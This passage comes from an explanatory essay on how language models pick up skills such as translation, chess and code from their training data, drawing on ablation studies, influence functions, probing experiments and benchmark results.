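P is the average share of the output's sequences that appear in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output. R has more weight, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. A word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit, which is useful for languages with many word endings. Briakou and colleagues used BLEU for translation into English and chrF for translation out of it, so a 10-point difference in one direction isn't equivalent to a 10-point difference in the other.

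The researchers also used BLEU to check the quality of the sentence pairs from their search. They trained an ordinary French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of the pairs, and it scored 37.3. The same kind of system scored 38.1 when trained on as many pairs from a standard collection. The pairs in PaLM's text were therefore good enough to teach translation, though this doesn't prove that PaLM learned from them.

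### Prompts found in the corpus

Most of the translations followed no regular layout, but in some, each sentence appeared next to its translation with a label and a colon in front. The most common kind of label was the language's name in English, such as "French:" (1,464 times). The others were a word for "translation", such as "Traduction:" (1,305); the language's name for itself, such as "Français:" (981); and a code, such as "FR:" (568).

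Researchers who test translation normally use the English names of languages in their prompts. Briakou and colleagues tried the languages' own names on the full PaLM model. Without examples in the prompt, this change raised PaLM's average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF, and the share of replies in the right language from 69.1% to 97.2%. The usual prompt had made PaLM look worse at translation than it was. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 50.3 with either kind of name. For translation into English, using the languages' own names brought no overall gain.

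This connects the skill only loosely to the corpus. The search had found no Arabic or Serbian labels that used the language's own name, yet such labels raised the Arabic score from 20.0 to 50.9 and the Serbian score from 3.3 to 55.3. They lowered the Indonesian score from 58.9 to 27.3. A simpler explanation for most of the gains is that a word in a language makes further text in that language more likely, whether or not the word often comes before a translation.

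### Training without the translations

To test whether the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. They left out computer code and sorted the remaining blocks into English (84.4%), other single languages (14.1%), bilingual text without detected translations (1.0%) and text with translations (0.5%).

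They then removed one group after another and filled the gap with text from another group, so that the total stayed the same. Other bilingual text replaced the translations, text in single foreign languages replaced all the bilingual text, and finally English replaced everything else. These are the average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian:

| Model and test | All text | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
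|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
| 1 billion, out of English, five examples (chrF) | 30.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 billion, out of English, five examples (chrF) | 47.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |

Removing 0.5% of the text lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 BLEU points, from 12.5 to 5.1. Removing the rest of the bilingual text lowered it by only 1.2 more. With five examples in the prompt, the score into English still fell from 14.8 to 8.9, so the examples didn't make up for the missing translations. This is good evidence that the smaller model learned much of its skill in these languages from incidental translations. For languages with less text, the smaller model translated so badly to begin with that its scores provide little evidence.

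The larger model lost only 1.8 points without examples and 3.0 with five. It also translated into English slightly better when all bilingual text was removed than when only the translations were, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean nothing.

Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak evidence. French and English share an alphabet and many similar words, so a model might connect them without seeing translations. The larger model scored 17.3 even when the researchers tried to give it only English, and its remaining skill was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet. (Its score with five examples was even higher, at 25.9, but in every row of the published table the five-example scores into English are the same for the last two conditions. This looks like a copying error, so the score without examples is safer evidence.)

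The larger model may also have learned from translations that the filter missed. A model eight times larger could learn facts that are about 11 times rarer, according to the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies. If the filter missed one translation in ten, and translation behaved like those invented facts, the larger model might still have seen enough translations to learn from. This comparison is rough, because learning to translate isn't the same as memorising facts.

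Training both models on the same amount of text also complicates the comparison, because it probably left the larger one under-trained. Two sizes are also too few to predict what would happen at PaLM's size, which is more than 60 times that of the larger model. The experiment therefore can't show how much of PaLM's skill depended on the translations in its corpus.

### Which bilingual pages matter?

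In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated translations from other bilingual text more directly. They built three training sets, each with 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish, all from FineWeb-Edu and its multilingual relative FineWeb2.

To find bilingual pages, they estimated the share of each page in each language and calculated the entropy, a measure of how mixed the page is:

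H = −Σ P(language) · log P(language)

A page in one language has an entropy of 0. The researchers examined pages above 0.1, where about 2% or more of the text is in a second language (using natural logarithms). A language model then removed pages that weren't really bilingual and sorted the rest by type. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual. Of that, 14% consisted of translations, 72% mixed the languages without translating, and 14% had unrelated text in each language.

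Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters for each language pair. One saw all the text, one saw no bilingual pages, and the other two got back either the translated pages or the mixed ones. The average scores over six directions, with five examples in the prompt, were:

| Training text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual pages | 9.8 |
| Translated pages put back | 20.2 |
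| Mixed-language pages put back | 12.4 |

The translated pages made up about 0.3% of the corpus but restored most of the lost skill. The mixed pages were about five times as common but restored far less of it. A general lack of foreign text can't explain this, since every model saw billions of tokens in both languages.

Many of the translated French pages came from thesis archives, where students had written abstracts in two languages. Others came from dictionaries and travel sites. The people who wrote these pages, like the guitarists who typed out tabs, were writing for human readers.

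When asked to translate English into German, the models trained without bilingual pages replied in German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the models trained on everything. When they did reply in German, they scored 7.7 BLEU instead of 17.4. They often kept the rough meaning but lost details, for instance by leaving out "immediately" or translating "kids" as the German word for "family".

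Other skills that involve two languages declined much less. When the model read a passage in one language and answered a question in another, its score fell from 30.4 to 27.5. On a similar test, it rose slightly. Sentences with the same meaning still had similar representations inside the models, but individual words matched their translations less well. At layer 6, the share of words whose closest match was the right translation fell from 40.7% to 19.7%. So the models seem to have learned from separate pages that two languages describe the same things, but they needed translated pages to learn which words correspond.

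The remaining 9.8 BLEU doesn't prove that a model can learn to translate without seeing any translations, because a long English page with one translated French sentence could fall below the entropy threshold and stay in the "monolingual" text. Shao and colleagues also tested only one size of model, so they couldn't check whether the effect shrinks in larger ones. Training each of the 12 models took about 6,100 GPU hours, which helps explain why few researchers run such experiments.

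### Copying first, translating later

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracked how translation developed during training. Körner, Matveev and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved a copy after every 185 million tokens, saving 200 copies in all. Half of the text was English, and the rest was split equally among the other eight languages.

The researchers tested how well each saved copy of the model translated single words. Each prompt gave five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. The test had 100 words for each of the 72 directions between the nine languages. In 77.1% of cases, the translation shares no tokens with the original word, so a model can't produce it by copying.

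Early in training, the model mostly copied, first repeating words from the examples and then, increasingly, the word it was supposed to translate. Between about 7 and 15 billion tokens of training, copying accounted for up to 56.3% of its answers. Partial copying could also cause errors. When asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model kept the first three letters and wrote "irréparable".

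After about 11 billion tokens of training, the model began to translate words with no shared tokens. Wrong copies then became rarer, and when training ended at 37 billion tokens, the model got 32.1% of all the words right. EuroLLM, a model of similar size trained on 4 trillion tokens, got 61.1%, so this experiment covers only the early part of learning.

The model seems to have developed much of the skill before it showed in its answers. Körner and colleagues combined the model's middle layers at 18.8 billion tokens with the first and last layers of the finished model, and the result reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. Copying and translating also depend on partly separate mechanisms. When the team halved the strength of some weights in the finished model's first three layers, exact copies fell from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

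The order resembles the one suggested earlier for guitar tab, in which a model would copy a bar before it learned to change the chord. But this order doesn't show that the model learned to translate without seeing translations. The researchers hadn't added any on purpose, but they checked the training text for incidental ones. They used LaBSE to search text from 51 points in training for pairs of sentences that were closer to each other than to their other near matches. The share of sentences with a match ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish, and stayed about the same throughout training.

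These figures aren't comparable with PaLM's 0.34%. Briakou and colleagues looked for a sentence and its translation in the same piece of text, while Körner and colleagues searched all the text since the previous saved copy, so the two sentences could come from different pages. Körner and colleagues also counted the matches without training another model on text that lacked them. Their experiment is good evidence about the order in which translation develops, but weak evidence about its source.

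Körner and colleagues also tried to predict when the model would first translate a word correctly. They counted how often the word, its translation, and the two within 150 characters of each other had appeared in the training text. Together these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in timing. Some of the rest may be due to chance or to the difficulty of the word, but the counts also give every page equal weight, and some pages may be more useful than others.

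### Estimating the influence of one document

Influence functions try to find the documents that mattered most. For a training document z and an output z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss on z. If the same changes would improve predictions of both z and z′, training on z probably helped with z′, and the score tends to be positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the overall loss curves as the weights change. Dividing by it gives less importance to changes that would greatly increase the overall loss.

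For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used ablations to check whether influence scores are right. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without sentences that show a grammar rule, such as "himself" referring back to a boy. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions, so a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

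The results depended heavily on what they removed. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences showed the right grammar. For "himself" and similar words, at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found those words every time. Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

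Facts were harder to trace. With a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and most mentioned only one. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, less than expected, so the model seems to have learned many facts from indirect evidence or guessed them well. Sindlinger and colleagues used one training run for each setting and no more than 5.6 billion tokens, so larger models may behave differently.

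Ruis and colleagues had already applied influence functions to much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that models solving mathematical problems draw more on documents that demonstrate a procedure, such as a worked formula or code, than on documents that contain the answer. By analogy, a lesson on how chords fit the frets could influence a model's tablature for many songs. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that for factual questions, where the ranking is easier to check, the top 500 documents included one supporting the answer in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also note that Ruis and colleagues did not isolate the property being studied, as an ablation would.

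Other work gives similar reasons for caution. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method was best at every task. Checking a ranking by retraining can also take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for that step.

Exact matching is much simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute released in 2025, finds stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training text. A match shows that the words were in that text, and a long, unusual match strongly suggests that the model memorised them. But a match doesn't measure influence, and a model using a skill such as translation often produces sentences that nobody has written before.

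### How to trace guitar tab

A study of guitar tab could start with an open corpus and count tabs, chord dictionaries and guitar lessons separately. It would then compare a model trained on the whole corpus with models trained without one of these kinds of page, with other text added to replace what was removed. If ordinary prose replaced the tabs, the model would also lose practice with aligned columns, so the study should also try tables or computer code as the replacement.

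The researchers would need to score the frets separately from the layout. They could compare the probability a model gives to the correct A minor bar with the probability it gives to the same bar with one wrong fret. They could repeat the test on models of several sizes to see whether the effect is smaller in larger models, as it was for translation.

Influence functions could use the same two bars. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, which here would give

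ΔI(z) = I(z, correct bar) − I(z, wrong bar)

Pages that only help with hyphens and string names should then mostly cancel out. If the highest-ranked pages were tabs with A minor chords, the model probably learned the shape from tab. If they were chord dictionaries that list A minor as `x02210`, the model may have adapted the shape from that notation. Training a model without the highest-ranked pages would test either explanation.

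Named songs would need a search for copies. Exact matching would return false matches, because rows of hyphens appear in nearly every tab, and it would miss copies with different spacing. The search should compare the order of strings and frets, and allow for the same notes being played elsewhere on the neck, as in the two versions of "Blackened".

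## Was chess an untaught skill?

Chess players record their games in plain text and post them online, as guitarists do with tablature. In September 2023 an OpenAI model turned out to play chess well, and it seemed to have learned the game from ordinary web text. Three months later OpenAI disclosed that it had selected chess games for the training data of a different model, GPT-4.

### Writing down games and rating players

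Most chess games online are in PGN (Portable Game Notation). Here is a very short one:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "900"]
[BlackElo "850"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The lines in brackets give the players' names and ratings and the result (1-0 means White won). White's move and Black's reply follow each number. Each square has a letter for its column and a digit for its row, and a square on its own, such as "e4", means that a pawn moves there. A capital letter stands for another piece, such as Q for the queen or N for a knight, "x" marks a capture, and "#" means checkmate.

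PGN lists the moves but not the positions of the pieces. To predict "Qxf7#" with confidence, a model has to infer from the earlier moves that White's queen is on h5, that nothing blocks its path to f7, and that the bishop on c4 protects it from capture by the king.

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated Rₒ should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400))

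where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 0.91 per game. Only differences in rating matter, so each group of players has its own scale. A rating from the website Lichess is usually higher than the same player's rating from FIDE, the international federation. This makes it risky to compare ratings from different tests of language models.

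### A model that could play

Before September 2023, language models mostly seemed bad at chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo when the user pasted in the whole game so far before every move. Grant Slatton hoped for a similar level from GPT-4 and gave it long instructions and descriptions of the board, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead.

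On 18 September, Slatton (2023) reported that a new model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at about 1800 Elo. It was a completion model, which continues a text instead of answering chat messages. He gave it a PGN header for a game between grandmasters, followed by the moves so far, and took its continuation as the next move. The model beat Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, at level 4, which he estimated at 1700 Elo, but lost at level 5, which he estimated at 2000. Someone who replied to him had run 150 games between the model and Stockfish and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

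In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected the model to Lichess, where it played a few dozen games. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. He gave no Elo rating, but he tested the model on thousands of puzzles from real games. The model did only half as well when he replaced the moves leading to a puzzle with a bizarre but legal sequence that ended in the same position.

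An ordinary chess program would choose its move from the position alone. Carlini suggested that the model might have predicted weak moves because the strange moves made a game between weak players more likely. They might also have made the model lose track of where the pieces were. Another of his tests fits the idea that the model imitates players. He started a game with the "Bongcloud", a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, and the model predicted that Black would do the same, which is a terrible move but a good guess about what people do in Bongcloud games.

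The largest of these tests is Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard*, which used 878 games in all (his summary gives 858). These are the results against Stockfish, except that the last row also includes 21 games against a program that moved at random:

| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | about 1750 |
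| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | about 1300 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 73 | 99% | none |

The 16% conflicts less with Carlini than it seems to, because only 0.3% of the model's 23,066 moves were illegal. Games averaged about 50 moves, so even a rare error affects many of them. Most of the "illegal moves" were not really moves. In 49 games the model wrote "1-0", usually when it was losing as Black, which Acher thought could count as resigning. In others it began a comment or left out which piece a pawn should become. By his count, only 1.4% of games contained an illegal move that a simple correction couldn't fix.

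His rating for the model also depends on such choices. It was 1743 if he left out games with illegal moves and 1696 if he counted them as losses. It was higher when he set the model to always choose the most likely token, which is how he arrived at 1750, give or take 50. Putting less famous players and lower ratings in the header made no clear difference.

Memorised games can't explain this level of play. Acher began 73 further games with ten random moves, and the model then made an illegal move in only two of them. Carlini also reported that the model played well in positions that had never occurred online.

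### What OpenAI disclosed

Slatton didn't know how much chess the model had trained on, and guessed that it might be every professional game on record. Carlini guessed that most games people post online are of high quality, so predicting the next word happens to mean predicting a good move. If Carlini is right, the model's chess skill would be a by-product of training on web text.

In December 2023 OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. One of its tests used chess puzzles. In an appendix on how they prepared the puzzles, the researchers report that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included in pretraining".

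Somebody almost certainly added this collection of games on purpose. A general web scrape would also pick up unrated games and games by weaker players, like the one above. To apply a minimum rating, OpenAI needed rated games and a program that read the ratings. The appendix doesn't give the number of games, their source or the reason for including them.

The disclosure concerns GPT-4. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says in a footnote that the models in its experiments share GPT-4's pretraining data but don't include GPT-3.5. The claim that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on the same games is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since the two models came from the same company within months of each other. The model's rating is also close to the limit of 1800, but this is weak evidence because the ratings may be on different scales.

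Samples from other OpenAI models provide better support. A completion model that starts from an empty document and samples tokens by their probabilities should produce each kind of document about as often as it occurred in training. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that chess games made up 4% of such samples from davinci-002 and 1% from the smaller babbage-002. Chess was probably a smaller share of tokens, because a chess game is shorter than most documents. The models might also have seen more chess in later training than in pretraining. Even so, 1% of documents is far more than one would expect for a hobby with its own notation.

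### A small model that learned only from games

Adam Karvonen tested whether chess games alone are enough to teach a language model chess. He trained Chess-GPT, a model with 50 million parameters, to predict 5 million PGN games one character at a time, without ever giving it the rules or the position of the pieces. After a day of training on four consumer graphics cards, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. At that rate, it has about a 92% chance of playing a 40-move game without an illegal move (0.998⁴⁰). With a few more days of training, a model reached 1500.

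Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of the model's games and found that, by the tenth turn, none of them matched any game in the training data, so the model couldn't have been copying whole games.

He then looked for the board inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen trained linear probes to read the board from them. For each square, a probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for every possible content (empty, or one of the 12 kinds of white and black piece) and picks the highest:

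content of square s = the c with the largest value of w(s, c) · a

Here a is the list of activations and w(s, c) is a list of weights that the probe learns from games where the answer is known. Across 10,000 games, the probes identified 99.2% of squares correctly. If mistakes on different squares were independent, about 60% of boards (0.992⁶⁴) would be completely right.

A linear probe is too simple to replay a chess game, so the model must have done most of the computation needed to turn the list of moves into a board position. The probes worked when Karvonen labelled pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which suggests that the model handles both colours the same way.

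The activations also contained information about the players' strength. A probe separated players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for a probe on an untrained model. This makes Carlini's first explanation plausible, because a model can use an estimate of the players' strength to predict their moves.

A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose a move. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the moves change. Gurnee and colleagues did this kind of experiment with the character count in Claude, and Karvonen had begun similar ones when he published these results.

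Chess-GPT makes the larger model's skill less mysterious, since it is much smaller and learned to play nearly as well from a few million games. But it trained only on chess. A general model has to learn chess alongside everything else, and the experiments on invented biographies suggest that it may learn very little if chess makes up too small a share of its training text.

### Why did other models play so badly?

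In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight told each model to act as a chess grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation. Dataconomy (2024) lists Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Command R among the open models that did badly. The chat models gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o also did far worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which kept winning when Dynomight made Stockfish stronger.

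A forum summary, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists Dynomight's four proposed explanations. Large base models might be able to play chess until instruction tuning ruins the skill. OpenAI's model might have trained on more chess, or its network design might suit the game better. Or different kinds of training data might compete.

Many readers preferred a fifth explanation, that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess program. The Bongcloud game and the effect of strange earlier moves count against this. On Hacker News, derefr suggested that the model might instead hand the game to another language model trained mostly on chess, which could explain those results. Nobody seems to have found evidence of this, and Chess-GPT shows that it isn't necessary.

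The case for more chess data is stronger. The open base models also played badly, even though they had not gone through chat tuning. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform* objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, when such models are usually tested by giving them a text to continue. This may have hidden some ability. Acher's results avoid the problem. OpenAI's completion model text-davinci-003 received the same kind of PGN prompt and still made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games.

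Filtering may be one reason why models trained mostly on web text see little chess. In a list of moves like the one above, every third word is a move number, so only about 67% of the words contain a letter, short of the 80% in the Gopher rules. A page of bare moves would fail, although a page with enough discussion of the game could pass. (Some sites leave out the space after the move number, which would get a list past the letter rule.)

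More chess data can't explain everything, because GPT-4 had trained on the selected games and still played at a rating of only about 1300 in Acher's tests. He took this as the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. But GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may differ in many other ways, and Acher also had to prompt them differently. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the moves as one continuous game and GPT-4 the moves as a series of chat messages.

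In Dynomight's second round of tests, two changes to the prompt together made GPT-4o play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (Willison, 2024, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*). Dynomight added three examples of a game and a suitable reply, and told the model to repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. These changes left GPT-4o's weights the same, so chat tuning had not destroyed the skill.

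Repeating the moves may help because it recreates a familiar kind of document. When GPT-4o has just written out the game in PGN, the most likely continuation is another move, much as rows of hyphens make more guitar tab likely. Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation, since gpt-3.5-turbo learned chess much better from games in a single block of text than from games split between the user's and the assistant's messages.

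The most plausible explanation is therefore that selected games taught OpenAI's models to continue PGN well, but the chat format often kept them from doing so. Willison noted at the time that no other company's model had shown any talent for chess, and he thought OpenAI's selected games explained the difference.

### Chess in 2025 and 2026

That is no longer true of other companies' models. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in a chess tournament among models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games. For every move, a model received the game in PGN and a one-line description of the current position, but no list of legal moves. A model that made four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. These were some of the ratings:

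| Model | Game Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's rating at 0, so only the gaps between these ratings are meaningful, and they can't be compared with human ratings or with Acher's. Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3, for example, corresponds to an expected score of about 86% against o3. Google hasn't disclosed whether it selected chess games for training, rewarded good play or did neither, so the ranking can't show where Gemini's skill came from.

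Models also play much better when they reason before each move. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, first had models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which mostly ran close to the 100-move limit, so it could avoid losing but seldom checkmated. Only o3 at medium effort won every game.

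Kolasani and colleagues tested models against an adjustable chess program. At low effort, o3, a leading reasoning model of 2025, reached about 758 Elo on a scale based on the website Chess.com. This rating is not directly comparable with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, which is about 1,000 points higher but on a different scale. The models also received no record of earlier moves, though they could ask for a picture of the board and a list of legal moves. A model that had learned chess by continuing PGN could not use that skill here, so the test is weak evidence of what models learned from recorded games.

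Language models still make illegal moves. *ChessBench* (2026) attributes this to a failure to keep track of the board, and reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The benchmark's formula implies that even the best model would lose up to 8.5% of its games to illegal moves. Anthropic's Claude wrote this summary in July 2026, and it has not been peer reviewed.

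The improvement is evidence that the model has trouble working out which moves are legal. But more than a quarter of its moves were still illegal when it had the list, and poor board tracking can't easily explain that. The model may also have had trouble following the instructions or writing moves in the required form. Next-token training doesn't have to result in poor tracking, since the probes could recover nearly the whole board from Chess-GPT.

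### Applying the conditions for an untaught skill

Chess meets the condition on the training objective, as does everything learned in pretraining, but in GPT-4's case it fails the condition on data. OpenAI chose chess games for the training data and kept only those of stronger players. It may have wanted to improve the model's reasoning in general rather than its chess, but it still selected the data for skill at chess.

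gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably fails the same condition, but this is unproven. It is also unknown whether OpenAI targeted chess in post-training for either model. One reply to Slatton noted that somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and guessed that this explained the new model's strength. A public test could lead a developer to add chess data or reward good moves, but nobody has shown that this one did.

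A model's behaviour can show that it learned chess from human games, but not whether someone selected those games for its training. Users had good reasons to think the skill was untaught, since the model was sold for writing text, imitated human habits such as the Bongcloud opening, and made mistakes that no chess program would make. The same is true of a model trained on selected games, because those games were also records of people playing.

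The same uncertainty applies to guitar tab in commercial models. If a developer added a collection of tabs to the training data, users would see much the same output as if a crawler had found the tabs by chance. Outsiders learned of the selected chess games only because OpenAI mentioned them while explaining how it had prepared puzzles for an experiment on another subject.

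## How are such skills found after a model is released?

Developers can't try every kind of request before they release a model, so users often find skills that nobody had announced. For example, someone discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess by giving it the start of a recorded game. One successful prompt is enough to reveal a skill, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one.

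### What a failed prompt proves

Arram Sabeti (2020) argues in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* that if GPT-3 fails at a task, that proves only that the prompt didn't work. To show how much the wording matters, he had GPT-3 write openings for a story called "They Come From The Earth", changing only the line above the title. One line introduced an award-winning short story, and another a story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction.

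Sabeti collected five openings for each of four versions of the prompt. The "award winning" ones were more literary, while the fan fiction was plainer and had more mistakes in spelling and grammar. He judged them himself and knew which prompt had produced each one, so this was only a demonstration. But the results fit the earlier account of a prompt as the start of a document. A model that predicts fan fiction well will write like an average fan-fiction author, even if it can write better.

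Poor prompting may also explain why GPT-3 failed the test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. An online bibliography, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists a 2020 result by Brockman whose title reports 69% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. Judging by the title, he had GPT-3 clarify the question in a dialogue first. If he chose the prompt by its score on the same questions, 69% may be somewhat too high, but GPT-3 could clearly do better than its original result. PaLM's translation also looked much worse than it was until researchers changed the names of the languages in the prompt.

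Repeating the same prompt helps only a little in finding a skill. A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰). Twenty failures are therefore good evidence that the success rate with that prompt is not much above 14%, but they are no evidence about the success rate with a different prompt.

A success is stronger evidence, but it also needs checking. The model may have guessed or copied a page it had memorised, or the user may have shown only the best of many attempts. Much of the result may also come from the human-written prompt. A commenter on the forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* expected people to favour examples in which this human contribution was hardest to see, because those make the model look most impressive. Scoring can also be wrong, as when FretBench marked correct sharps as errors.

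### Why fixed tests miss skills

Most formal testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that people write in advance. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) point out that a benchmark covers only the categories its creators thought of, so it can't test for "unknown unknowns".

Ordinary tests don't cover some of these skills, such as guitar tab. Once users notice one, someone can write a test for it, as the developer of FretBench did for guitar tab, but this doesn't help find skills that nobody has thought of.

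Benchmarks can also miss skills they cover. If a test is too hard, a model that has the skill weakly and a model that lacks it both score zero. This happened with GPT-3 and computer code.

### GPT-3 and computer code

In the summer of 2020, people with early access to GPT-3 began to show that it could write computer code from descriptions in plain English. Sharif Shameem got it to write JSX, a notation for building web pages, from requests such as five buttons with random colours. The code often worked or needed only small fixes. *Language & Coding Creativity* (Murati, 2022) lists code among the tasks GPT-3 could do, although OpenAI, where Murati worked, had built it only to predict the next word.

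OpenAI's own researchers also noticed in their early work with GPT-3 that it could write simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a Python function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call the ability "rudimentary" but say it excited them because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". They then built Codex by training GPT models further on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

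OpenAI may have known about the skill before users demonstrated it in the summer of 2020, since Chen and colleagues had collected the code for Codex that May. Users certainly made the skill public and showed how many kinds of code it covered.

To measure the skill, the researchers wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, and ran each model's answers against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. These are the results with one attempt at each problem:

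| Model | Parameters | Code in its training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | whatever the general corpus contained | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of its corpus came from GitHub | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | further training on GitHub code | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | further training on GitHub code | 28.8% |

GPT-3 may have been able to write simple programs, even though this table suggests it couldn't. An answer counted only if it passed every test, and a model that can write a few simple programs may still fail all 164 problems. The GPT model in the comparison was also much smaller than the full GPT-3.

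The table also suggests that the skill comes from training on code. GPT-J had half as many parameters as the GPT-3 model but was trained on far more code, and it solved more problems. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the ablations for translation.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a single attempt can hide. They generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

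pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of the 200 answers to a problem are correct, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt and about 75% with 100. Across the test, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. A tester who tried each problem once would have missed more than half of the problems the model could solve within 100 attempts.

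A computer can pick out the one correct program from many attempts by running the tests, but a guitarist who asked for 100 versions of a riff would have to play through them all.

### Players who made GPT-3 show its working

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type what their character says or does and a language model continues the story. In 2020 one of its settings, Dragon, used GPT-3. That July, players found that the model usually failed at arithmetic when they asked for an answer directly, but did better when it wrote out the steps. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists posts from the forum 4chan in which players got fictional characters, including a "wise wolf" named Holo, to write out the steps.

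Writing out intermediate steps can help a model multiply. A model asked for 17 × 24 has to produce the answer almost at once. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those numbers become part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to add them to get 408. The web contains many worked examples like this, so a story in which a patient character explains a sum makes the model more likely to write out the steps. The players who wrote such stories hadn't changed the model's weights.

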